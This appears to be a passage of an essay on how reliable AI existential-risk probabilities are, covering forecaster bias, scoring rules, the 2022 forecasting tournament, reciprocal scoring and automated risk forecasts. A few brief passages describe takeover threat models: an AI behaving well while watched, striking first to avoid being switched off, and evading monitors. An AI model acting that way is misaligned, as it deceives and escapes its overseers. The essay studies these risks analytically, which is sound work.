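The alien example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than it seems to. Readers who laugh at the 80% figure are confident that the right one is much lower, although they have no model of alien travel and no record of predicting landings. They rely on general knowledge, mainly that no one has confirmed a visit and nothing suggests that one is coming. This informal use of past cases is enough to rule out 80%. General knowledge may likewise rule out some figures for AI without showing which of the remaining figures is right.

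A government that permits open releases because nobody can estimate the risk has still decided that the benefits are worth whatever the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is a comparison between two probabilities that, on their account, nobody can estimate. One reader commented that if the uncertainty is so deep, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Their comparison is partly defensible, because people can know that ice makes a crash more likely without knowing how likely a crash is. But they would need a reason to think restrictions increase the risk, and they leave that argument for a later essay.

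Even a poor forecast can be useful. Grey and Segerie (2025) concede in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), but still regard expert estimates as useful for setting priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to agreeing when they write that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer trained forecasters' estimates to those of AI experts. If some guesses deserve more weight than others, they contain some information, though perhaps not enough to justify a costly policy.

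Low numbers need grounds as well. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader told Carlsmith that his 5% estimate amounted to about 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot. Someone who says 0.01% claims far more confidence. The philosopher David Thorstad has the opposite worry. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, he criticises people who assign a modest-looking probability, such as 1%, to a strong and implausible claim without substantial new evidence. He was discussing a different claim about humanity's future, but people often do the same with p(doom), treating 1% as a cautious estimate. The two critics differ about the starting point. A high number needs defending if an AI takeover is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, while a low number needs defending if a takeover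 is roughly what one should expect from building something more capable than ourselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the point about low numbers by putting the burden of proof on people who give high estimates, because advocates use those estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom. That burden includes answering the charge of upward bias. They would demand the same of low estimates if anyone used those to justify restrictions. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to argue first, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. It also assumes that companies should be free to build AI unless someone justifies restricting them. Drug regulators do the reverse and require a company to show that its product is safe before selling it, because patients bear the risk. People who think that AI companies are exposing everyone to danger would put the burden of proof on those companies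 too.

### Which way the estimates lean

The first argument that the estimates are biased upward concerns who gives them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and that this belief makes it easy to imagine the change going badly. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They suspect forecasters of bias too, because many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about existential risk.

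Carlsmith says part of this is true of him. The people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who were mostly worried already, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Tetlock's work as showing that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But the organisers brought the 22 participants together because they disagreed, so the gap can't show how far experts in general lean towards high estimates.

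Selection explains why high estimates cluster among safety researchers, but it doesn't show that those estimates are wrong. People who find a danger convincing go to work on it whether or not it is real, just as people who fear earthquakes may become seismologists. Loyalty and self-interest can also push estimates down. Huang, for example, who said 0%, runs a company that earns its money from the growth of AI.

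Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way forecasters are scored. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to pick the high end of their range. More exactly, the rule rewards reporting the average of that range, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each value is. Suppose someone thinks the risk is probably 0.1% but allows a one-in-ten chance that it is really 10%. The average is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure they consider most likely. Reporting it is not an error, because for someone with those beliefs, about £1.10 is the fair price of a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens.

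Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In 2021 Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Grey and Segerie, who collect these cases, report that forecasters' estimates were too low again the following year and that AI experts' estimates were lower still. In a 2022 survey, experts thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

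These misses concern how quickly AI improves, which belongs to the early steps of an argument like Carlsmith's. They are some evidence against the idea that forecasters exaggerate everything about AI, but they do not show that the same people underestimate the chance of losing control. Estimates could easily be too low at one step and too high at another, with capability coming sooner than forecasters expect and disaster following less often than safety researchers expect.

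### What new evidence can change

By late 2026 there was far more to observe than when Carlsmith wrote. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of p(doom), accepts that models can deceive under laboratory conditions and that existing alignment techniques fail in known ways. It calls such findings proximate and extinction the ultimate question. During the Covid pandemic, hospital admission rates were proximate and the share of infected people who died was ultimate, but epidemiologists could connect the two by counting deaths. Getting from deception in a test to a 15% chance of extinction takes a series of judgments about things that have never happened.

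Carlsmith's table shows how much such findings could matter. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly matches his premises to separate claims, such as whether capable systems will develop misaligned goals and then seek power. If events convinced everybody that such systems will exist and that people will want to build them, and the other 2021 figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's 5% would rise to about 10% and the superforecasters' 0.2% to about 0.3%. If misbehaving agents then convinced everybody that aligned systems are much harder to build, the figures would be about 25% and 0.5%. Even after a trillion-dollar disaster, they would be 38% and 2%. Documented misbehaviour can therefore raise an estimate several times over and still leave the two estimates far apart, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about whether people could stop a system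 after it had done serious damage.

People also cannot extrapolate from small AI failures to large ones the way they can with asteroids. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions, but an extinction by takeover would not be a larger version of these. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid cleanup. A system trying to gain power would have reason to behave well while people were watching, so a shortage of incidents would not be very reassuring.

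*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay, goes further and argues that evidence may never make people's estimates converge. New observations of an asteroid's orbit push every reasonable estimate in the same direction. But if a new AI model finds many unknown software flaws, someone who expects disaster will see capabilities outrunning control, while someone more hopeful will see a warning that makes governments act in time, so their estimates move further apart. According to the essay, a year without major incidents would fit both theories equally well.

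Quiet years can provide more evidence than the essay allows. Someone who believes the risk is 20% every year expects only a 33% chance of getting through five years safely, so five safe years favor negligible risk over that belief by about three to one. The essay's point does hold for people who expect danger only with superintelligence, since they also predicted quiet years.

Some of the later steps can also be measured. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still respond to it, and how often the response then works. Researchers can measure both frequencies in tests, and they are relevant to the step to which Carlsmith assigned 40% and the superforecasters 5%. The results would apply only to the systems and conditions tested. A monitor that catches nine in ten attempts by today's agents might catch far fewer attempts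 by a system that plans better than the people who built the monitor.

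## Whether anyone's skill at such forecasts can be tested

Researchers can measure how often a monitor catches a misbehaving agent, but they can't measure most of the other steps between today's systems and extinction. For those steps, a listener has only the forecaster's judgment. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions, and it is not obvious which other forecasts could be used to test that judgment instead.

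### Two ways to score a forecast

Calibration can't rank forecasters by itself, so tournaments use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. The most common is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

A low score is good. A forecaster who says 10% gets 0.01 if the event fails to happen and 0.81 if it happens. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

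log score = ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

The log score is never above zero, and higher scores are better. A 10% forecast gets −0.105 if the event doesn't happen and −2.303 if it does. The log and Brier scores differ most when a forecaster is confidently wrong. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −13.8.

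Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. Their expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Their expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope as *p* changes is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative above. So the expected log score also peaks at the honest answer. For someone who believes 10%, the numbers are:

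| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | −0.470 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 30% | 0.130 | −0.441 |

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. If a tournament penalized people by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, someone who believed the risk was 10% would do best to say 0%, because their expected penalty would be 0.10 rather than 0.18 for saying 10%.

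### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerator

Proper scoring rules penalize errors near zero only lightly. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% has overestimated it by a factor of 10,000, but the expected penalty per question is only 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the log score. Narayanan and Kapoor use this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to argue that someone who puts AI extinction at 1% may have a better record than someone who says one in a million only because of slightly better forecasts of everyday events. The same person could be overestimating rare events by orders of magnitude without anyone noticing.

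Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but reports 1% for any event less likely than that, so F is the better forecaster. They find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F outscores G.

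A footnote gives the reasoning. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below ε, which is true of 1% of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to the order of ε² and ε³. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average score over *N* questions varies by chance by about √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage can be detected only when this variation is much smaller than the advantage, which requires *N* to be around 1/ε⁴ (100 million) for the log score or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score.

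The footnote leaves out constant factors, and including them strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument on its own terms. The figures below come from redoing their calculation with the constants and are not their own. F's average advantage is ε²/4 with the log score and ε³/3 with the Brier score, and the variances are 0.25 and about 0.04. It then takes about two billion questions with the log score, and two trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

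But the result depends on F and G answering different questions. When two people forecast different events, most of the gap between their scores comes from whose events happened to turn out surprisingly, and F's tiny advantage has to show through that. If they forecast the *same* events, they get identical scores wherever they agree, and the luck cancels. The only noise left comes from the rare events themselves. On those, with the log score, F's average advantage is about ε/4 and the variance of the gap is also about ε/4. The number of rare questions needed is then

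1.645² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε ≈ 1,100,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. The Brier score needs about 800. Both figures are slightly too low, because a handful of surprises decides the result and the bell-curve approximation doesn't quite fit. Without it, they are about 1,400 and 1,000. Since only one question in a hundred is rare, a mixed set has to be a hundred times larger.

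| Questions that F and G answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different sets, with constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same set, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | roughly 100,000 | roughly 100,000 |
| The same set, with only events rarer than 1% | roughly 1,000 | roughly 1,000 |

The Brier score's disadvantage disappears when forecasters answer the same questions. People in a tournament usually do, so the lower rows are closer to real practice, but anyone comparing track records from different websites faces the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

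Larger disagreements take even fewer questions to test. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and another gives each of them one in a million. If none happens, the evidence favours one in a million by about 20 to 1, because the chance of that outcome is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, on the first forecast and over 99.9% on the second. If exactly one happens, the evidence favours 1% by about 500 to 1. So 300 such questions would usually be enough to detect systematic overestimation of rare events, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable".

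Finding the 300 questions is hard. They have to be independent, and 300 questions about AI disasters in the 2030s are not, because one fact, such as whether people can control very capable systems, might decide most of them. They also have to resemble extinction closely enough for skill to carry over. Lotteries and lightning strikes provide many rare events, but skill at forecasting those is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI disasters. Extinction itself is only one question. A better scoring rule would not fix this shortage of comparable questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that no existing record can distinguish a good 1% estimate of AI extinction from a bad one. But people can write and score more questions about AI disasters, so a few hundred is a plausible goal, unlike a trillion.

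### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to get careful forecasts of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects related to existential risk. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams to refine their individual forecasts and written reasons in a four-stage process. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasons. The participants therefore had far more time and motive to think than the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey.

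The questions were fairly precise. "Extinction" meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts it below 5,000 people, and "catastrophe" meant that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. These were the median answers:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
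| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and the middle half of their estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, that an AI would gain little by pursuing the millions of people who live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. The worried side replied that an AI could do it in several ways, such as with engineered diseases, that it might strike first to avoid being switched off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

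The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little risk that results will embarrass them. They add that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

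Some participants had a more mundane explanation for why there was so little convergence. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then, and another wished for calls instead of comment threads. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Tiredness may well have contributed, but a smaller project the institute ran later, with longer and closer discussion, also produced very little convergence.

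The format of the question changed people's answers far more than months of argument did. When the institute surveyed the general public, people who gave extinction risks as odds (such as "1 in 1,000") gave answers about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. A staff member said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts, who already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but a smaller effect could still be a thousandfold. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

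### Who has been right so far

The tournament also asked questions with early deadlines, so that the institute could later check whether accurate people held different views about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the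 current trend. The median of many participants' answers was more accurate than individual answers by about one standard deviation.

On the AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters. These questions covered three benchmarks and the year in which an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Like the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

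The forecasts about climate technology are a reason for caution about trusting the experts' 3% for extinction more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about green technology. Specialists may tend to expect more from their own subject.

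The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens claims from either side that the better forecasters agree with them. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well and most of them concerned technology, not disasters. Even if all 38 had been about rare events that didn't happen, the results would have favoured a forecaster who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance over one who gave each a 1% chance by only about 1.5 to 1.

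Later evidence about AI progress supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Such results bear on how soon dangerous systems might exist, but they don't show what those systems would do.

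More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. The extinction forecasts will be far less informative. Human survival to the end of 2030 would favour the superforecasters' 0.0001% over the experts' 0.02% by about 1.0002 to 1. Even survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only about 1.03 to 1, after a wait of 78 years.

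### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

For questions beyond 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring instead of waiting for the outcomes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

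The method assumes that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to be careful yourself. Karger and colleagues explain it with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write down 0 without thinking, all search the web briefly and write 100 million, or all build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. Any of these would win the prize, and once everybody expects the lazy answer, nobody gains by working harder. But if Anna always does the careful work and the others know that somebody in the group does, a lazy answer no longer wins. If the others also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

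A forecaster who has found an obscure article in another language might ignore it because the other team probably won't have seen it. Organisers can address this by using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers have to hide who is on which team.

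Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in an online experiment in June 2021. About 1,300 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some competed for prizes under the Brier score, some competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest had no reward for accuracy. The group matching the panel was as accurate as the Brier group on the main measure, and slightly less accurate on a measure that used their whole range of answers. Both groups were more accurate than the people with no incentive. In another study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how various policies would affect American deaths from Covid, and their answers converged.

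The experiment shows that when good evidence exists, paying people to predict good forecasters' answers makes them look for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but doubt that it applies to AI extinction, because the method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. The tournament gives reason to doubt both assumptions. After months of effort, its participants' estimates were still a factor of eight apart. Its medians are also public now, so participants in a future tournament could predict others' answers fairly well by looking up the old medians. Estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

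People with higher reciprocal scores, who were better at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scores and 0.24% among experts in the top fifth, compared with 3% among all AI experts. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, the low estimates should get more weight. Hadshar cites evidence that the two skills are correlated on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones.

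She also offers a less flattering explanation, that superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts, and the top fifth of the experts was only five people. A good reciprocal score shows that a person understands what informed people believe, which is useful because the most worried participants misjudged those beliefs. But if informed people all share a mistake, someone who shares it too will get the best score.

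Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such methods could save a great many lives, even though the gains may be small and may reach only one to five years ahead. That horizon would cover much of Hubinger's decade but would not extend to 2100, the deadline most surveys use.

### Forecasting smaller harms

Another substitute for waiting is to forecast harms small enough to observe. Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the Tetlock project that Harford described. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models forecast each outcome separately, and the dashboard shows the median of their answers. The outcomes are ranked by severity, up to the death of 10% of humanity. A harm can also reach most levels through illness or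 economic damage. One level, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses.

At launch, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's October column gives less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. AIRO reruns its models every week, which probably explains the difference, so anyone who quotes a figure should give its date. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June, and the panel gave 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100.

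The institute takes the models seriously mainly because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, which uses ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions, but thinks researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on unusual ones. Forecasters are known to be weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one. AIRO's models may therefore share the superforecasters' weakness. The four models also learned from much of the same text, including years of published p(doom) estimates, so their agreement is weaker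 evidence than agreement among four people who had worked separately.

AIRO's advantage is that its forecasts of less severe harms can be checked. If its models keep assigning a 10% probability to harms of a certain size and those harms happen 30% of the time, the error will be clear within a few years. Such a record would be much more relevant to AI catastrophe than a record of election forecasts. The institute can also ask its models hundreds of questions and could give people the same ones, a design that cuts the number needed from billions to thousands.

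Testing forecasters on small harms can't show whether they are right about how much less likely enormous ones are. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that AI kills a thousand people in some incident by 2030. One thinks each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident a tenth as likely, and the other thinks it makes one a third as likely. There are six such increases between a thousand deaths and a billion, so their figures for a billion deaths are 0.00005% and about 0.07%, roughly 1,400 times apart. No number of thousand-death incidents could show which of them is right. Larger incidents would help, since the two forecasters give 5% and 17% for 10,000 deaths, and 0.5% and 5.6% for 100,000. But that assumes the same pattern holds all the way up, as it does for asteroids. If a takeover is a different kind of event from an accident, the record of smaller incidents may give no sign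 of it beforehand.

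## How firm a probability is, and how to show it

Nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction against a relevant record, so listeners have to judge how much to rely on them. Two people may both say 5%, one after years of study and the other after a moment's thought. The percentage alone shows how probable each thinks the event is, but not how much evidence they have or how far new evidence would change their estimate.

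### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts have the same problem when they brief a president. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability of a judgment from confidence, which is how far analysts believe they have a sound basis for the judgment. They divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range and how much new information could change the estimate. The climate panel also rates confidence separately from probability.

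Evidence is reliable, as the term is used here, to the extent that a judgment depends on facts about the case and not on what the analyst believed beforehand. A 50% chance that a candidate will win an election may come from a rigorous study of a close race, or from someone who knows nothing about either candidate. People can also be nearly certain with little evidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, told President Bush that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was of course part of a weapons program. But he added that he could say so only with low confidence, because analysts couldn't find the rest of the program. Bush's policy was to attack only if a threat was imminent, and he decided not to strike.

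The range of reasonable opinion is how far apart the plausible estimates are. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. When Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. Obama learned more from that explanation than he would have from an average of the two figures.

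Responsiveness is how much analysts expect further study to change their estimate in the time available. When officials told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to look for more information. By spring 2011 they had run out of ways to get it, and every week of waiting gave bin Laden another chance to leave. The reactor at al-Kibar, by contrast, was years from producing weapons material, so waiting carried little risk.

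These distinctions are useful only if people can follow them, and two experiments suggest they can. In the first, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials three imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound that might hold hostages, and randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence. Each part separately influenced the officials' judgments of the decisions. In the second, members of the public with no special training could tell the parts apart when making their own political forecasts.

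In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this scheme to AI and conclude that the forecasts do badly on evidence and on the range of opinion. That seems right, but a forecast can do well on one part of the scheme and badly on another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models one of AI Impacts' extinction questions. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' agreement doesn't show that they have better evidence, because, as Kauk points out, they probably echo their training data, a weakness they share with AIRO's forecasters. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates hardly changed, but the upper ends of the ranges they gave rose by a few percentage points.

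Responsiveness is harder to judge for estimates about AI. Months of discussion changed few people's estimates in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that discussion has little effect on them. But Carlsmith's estimate changes with his mood, and an estimate that changes without new evidence is not firm.

### Two people at 5%

Suppose Ruth and Sam both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Ruth thinks it is 5% whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard, because she thinks the danger depends on other things. Sam thinks the chance is 0.1% if alignment is easy and 9.9% if it is hard, and he considers the two equally likely. His overall figure is

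0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 9.9% = 5%.

If someone offers Ruth and Sam a single bet on the catastrophe, they will agree about what it is worth. Now a laboratory tries its best alignment method on a much more capable system, and the method fails. Both of them think such a failure has an 80% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy, so it is four times likelier in the dangerous case. Sam now gives hard alignment a probability of 80%, and his estimate becomes

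0.8 × 9.9% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 7.94%.

Ruth stays at 5%. If the method had worked, she would also have stayed at 5%, and Sam would have dropped to 2.06%.

The difference affects how much each should pay for the experiment. Money is a poor measure of extinction, so replace it with a disaster that would cost £100 billion, keep the same probabilities, and suppose that a safeguard costing £6 billion would prevent it. At 5%, the expected loss is £5 billion, and neither Ruth nor Sam would buy the safeguard. The experiment can't change Ruth's mind, so to her it is worth nothing. Sam would buy the safeguard if the method failed and go without it if the method worked. He thinks each result equally likely, so his expected cost is

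0.5 × £6 billion + 0.5 × £2.06 billion = £4.03 billion.

That is £0.97 billion less than before, so Sam should pay up to that much for the experiment. An experiment that settled whether alignment was hard would be worth £1.95 billion to him. The value depends on the decision as well as on his uncertainty. If the safeguard cost only £1 billion, he would buy it whatever the laboratory's test showed, so the test would be worth nothing to him either.

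Sam's two possible future estimates, 7.94% and 2.06%, average exactly 5%. For anyone who updates correctly, the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals their current estimate. Someone who says "5%, but I expect that to go up as I learn more" should already have a higher figure, unless they think a small rise is likely and see a smaller chance of a large fall that balances it.

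A firm estimate is not necessarily a good one. Ruth may be firm because she has examined the question closely and found that the difficulty of alignment matters little, or she may just be stubborn. We would need to know her reasons to tell which.

### Which single number to report

Sam had only two possibilities to average. Most people's uncertainty covers a wider spread, and with AI it is often lopsided, because a risk that is probably tiny might be huge. Imagine someone who divides their belief like this:

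| What the risk might be | Weight given to it | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 0.035% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The median is 0.1%, since more than half of the weight lies at or below that figure and less than half lies below it. The mean is about 4.3%. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully give either number as a "best guess", though the mean is more than 40 times the median.

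The mean is the right number to use for a bet, and proper scoring rules also reward it. Someone who used the median to price tickets that pay £100 if the event happens would sell them for 10p each and lose over £4 per ticket on average. Narayanan and Kapoor object that what we intuitively call a person's true belief may be closer to the median. That may well describe how people talk. An interviewee who thinks the risk is "probably about one in a thousand" is likely to say so and leave out the 5% weight on something far worse.

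The drawback of a mean is that it can depend heavily on the least likely possibility. More than half of the 4.3% comes from the bottom row. If this person cut the weight on a 50% risk from 5% to 1% and moved the other four points to a 0.1% risk, the mean would fall to 2.3% and the median would not change. Hardly anyone can tell from introspection whether they give a possibility 5% or 1%. A forecaster whose mean depends on such a judgment should mention it, because that is the best place for a critic to challenge the estimate.

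This gap exists within one person's beliefs, whereas the gap between the median and mean in the AI Impacts survey comes from differences between people. Combining different people's numbers raises further problems.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small risks. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

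P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's probability should be

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand, a hundred times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that comes from the chance of a mistake, so refining the one in a million would be a waste of effort. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, a physicist who said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no error.

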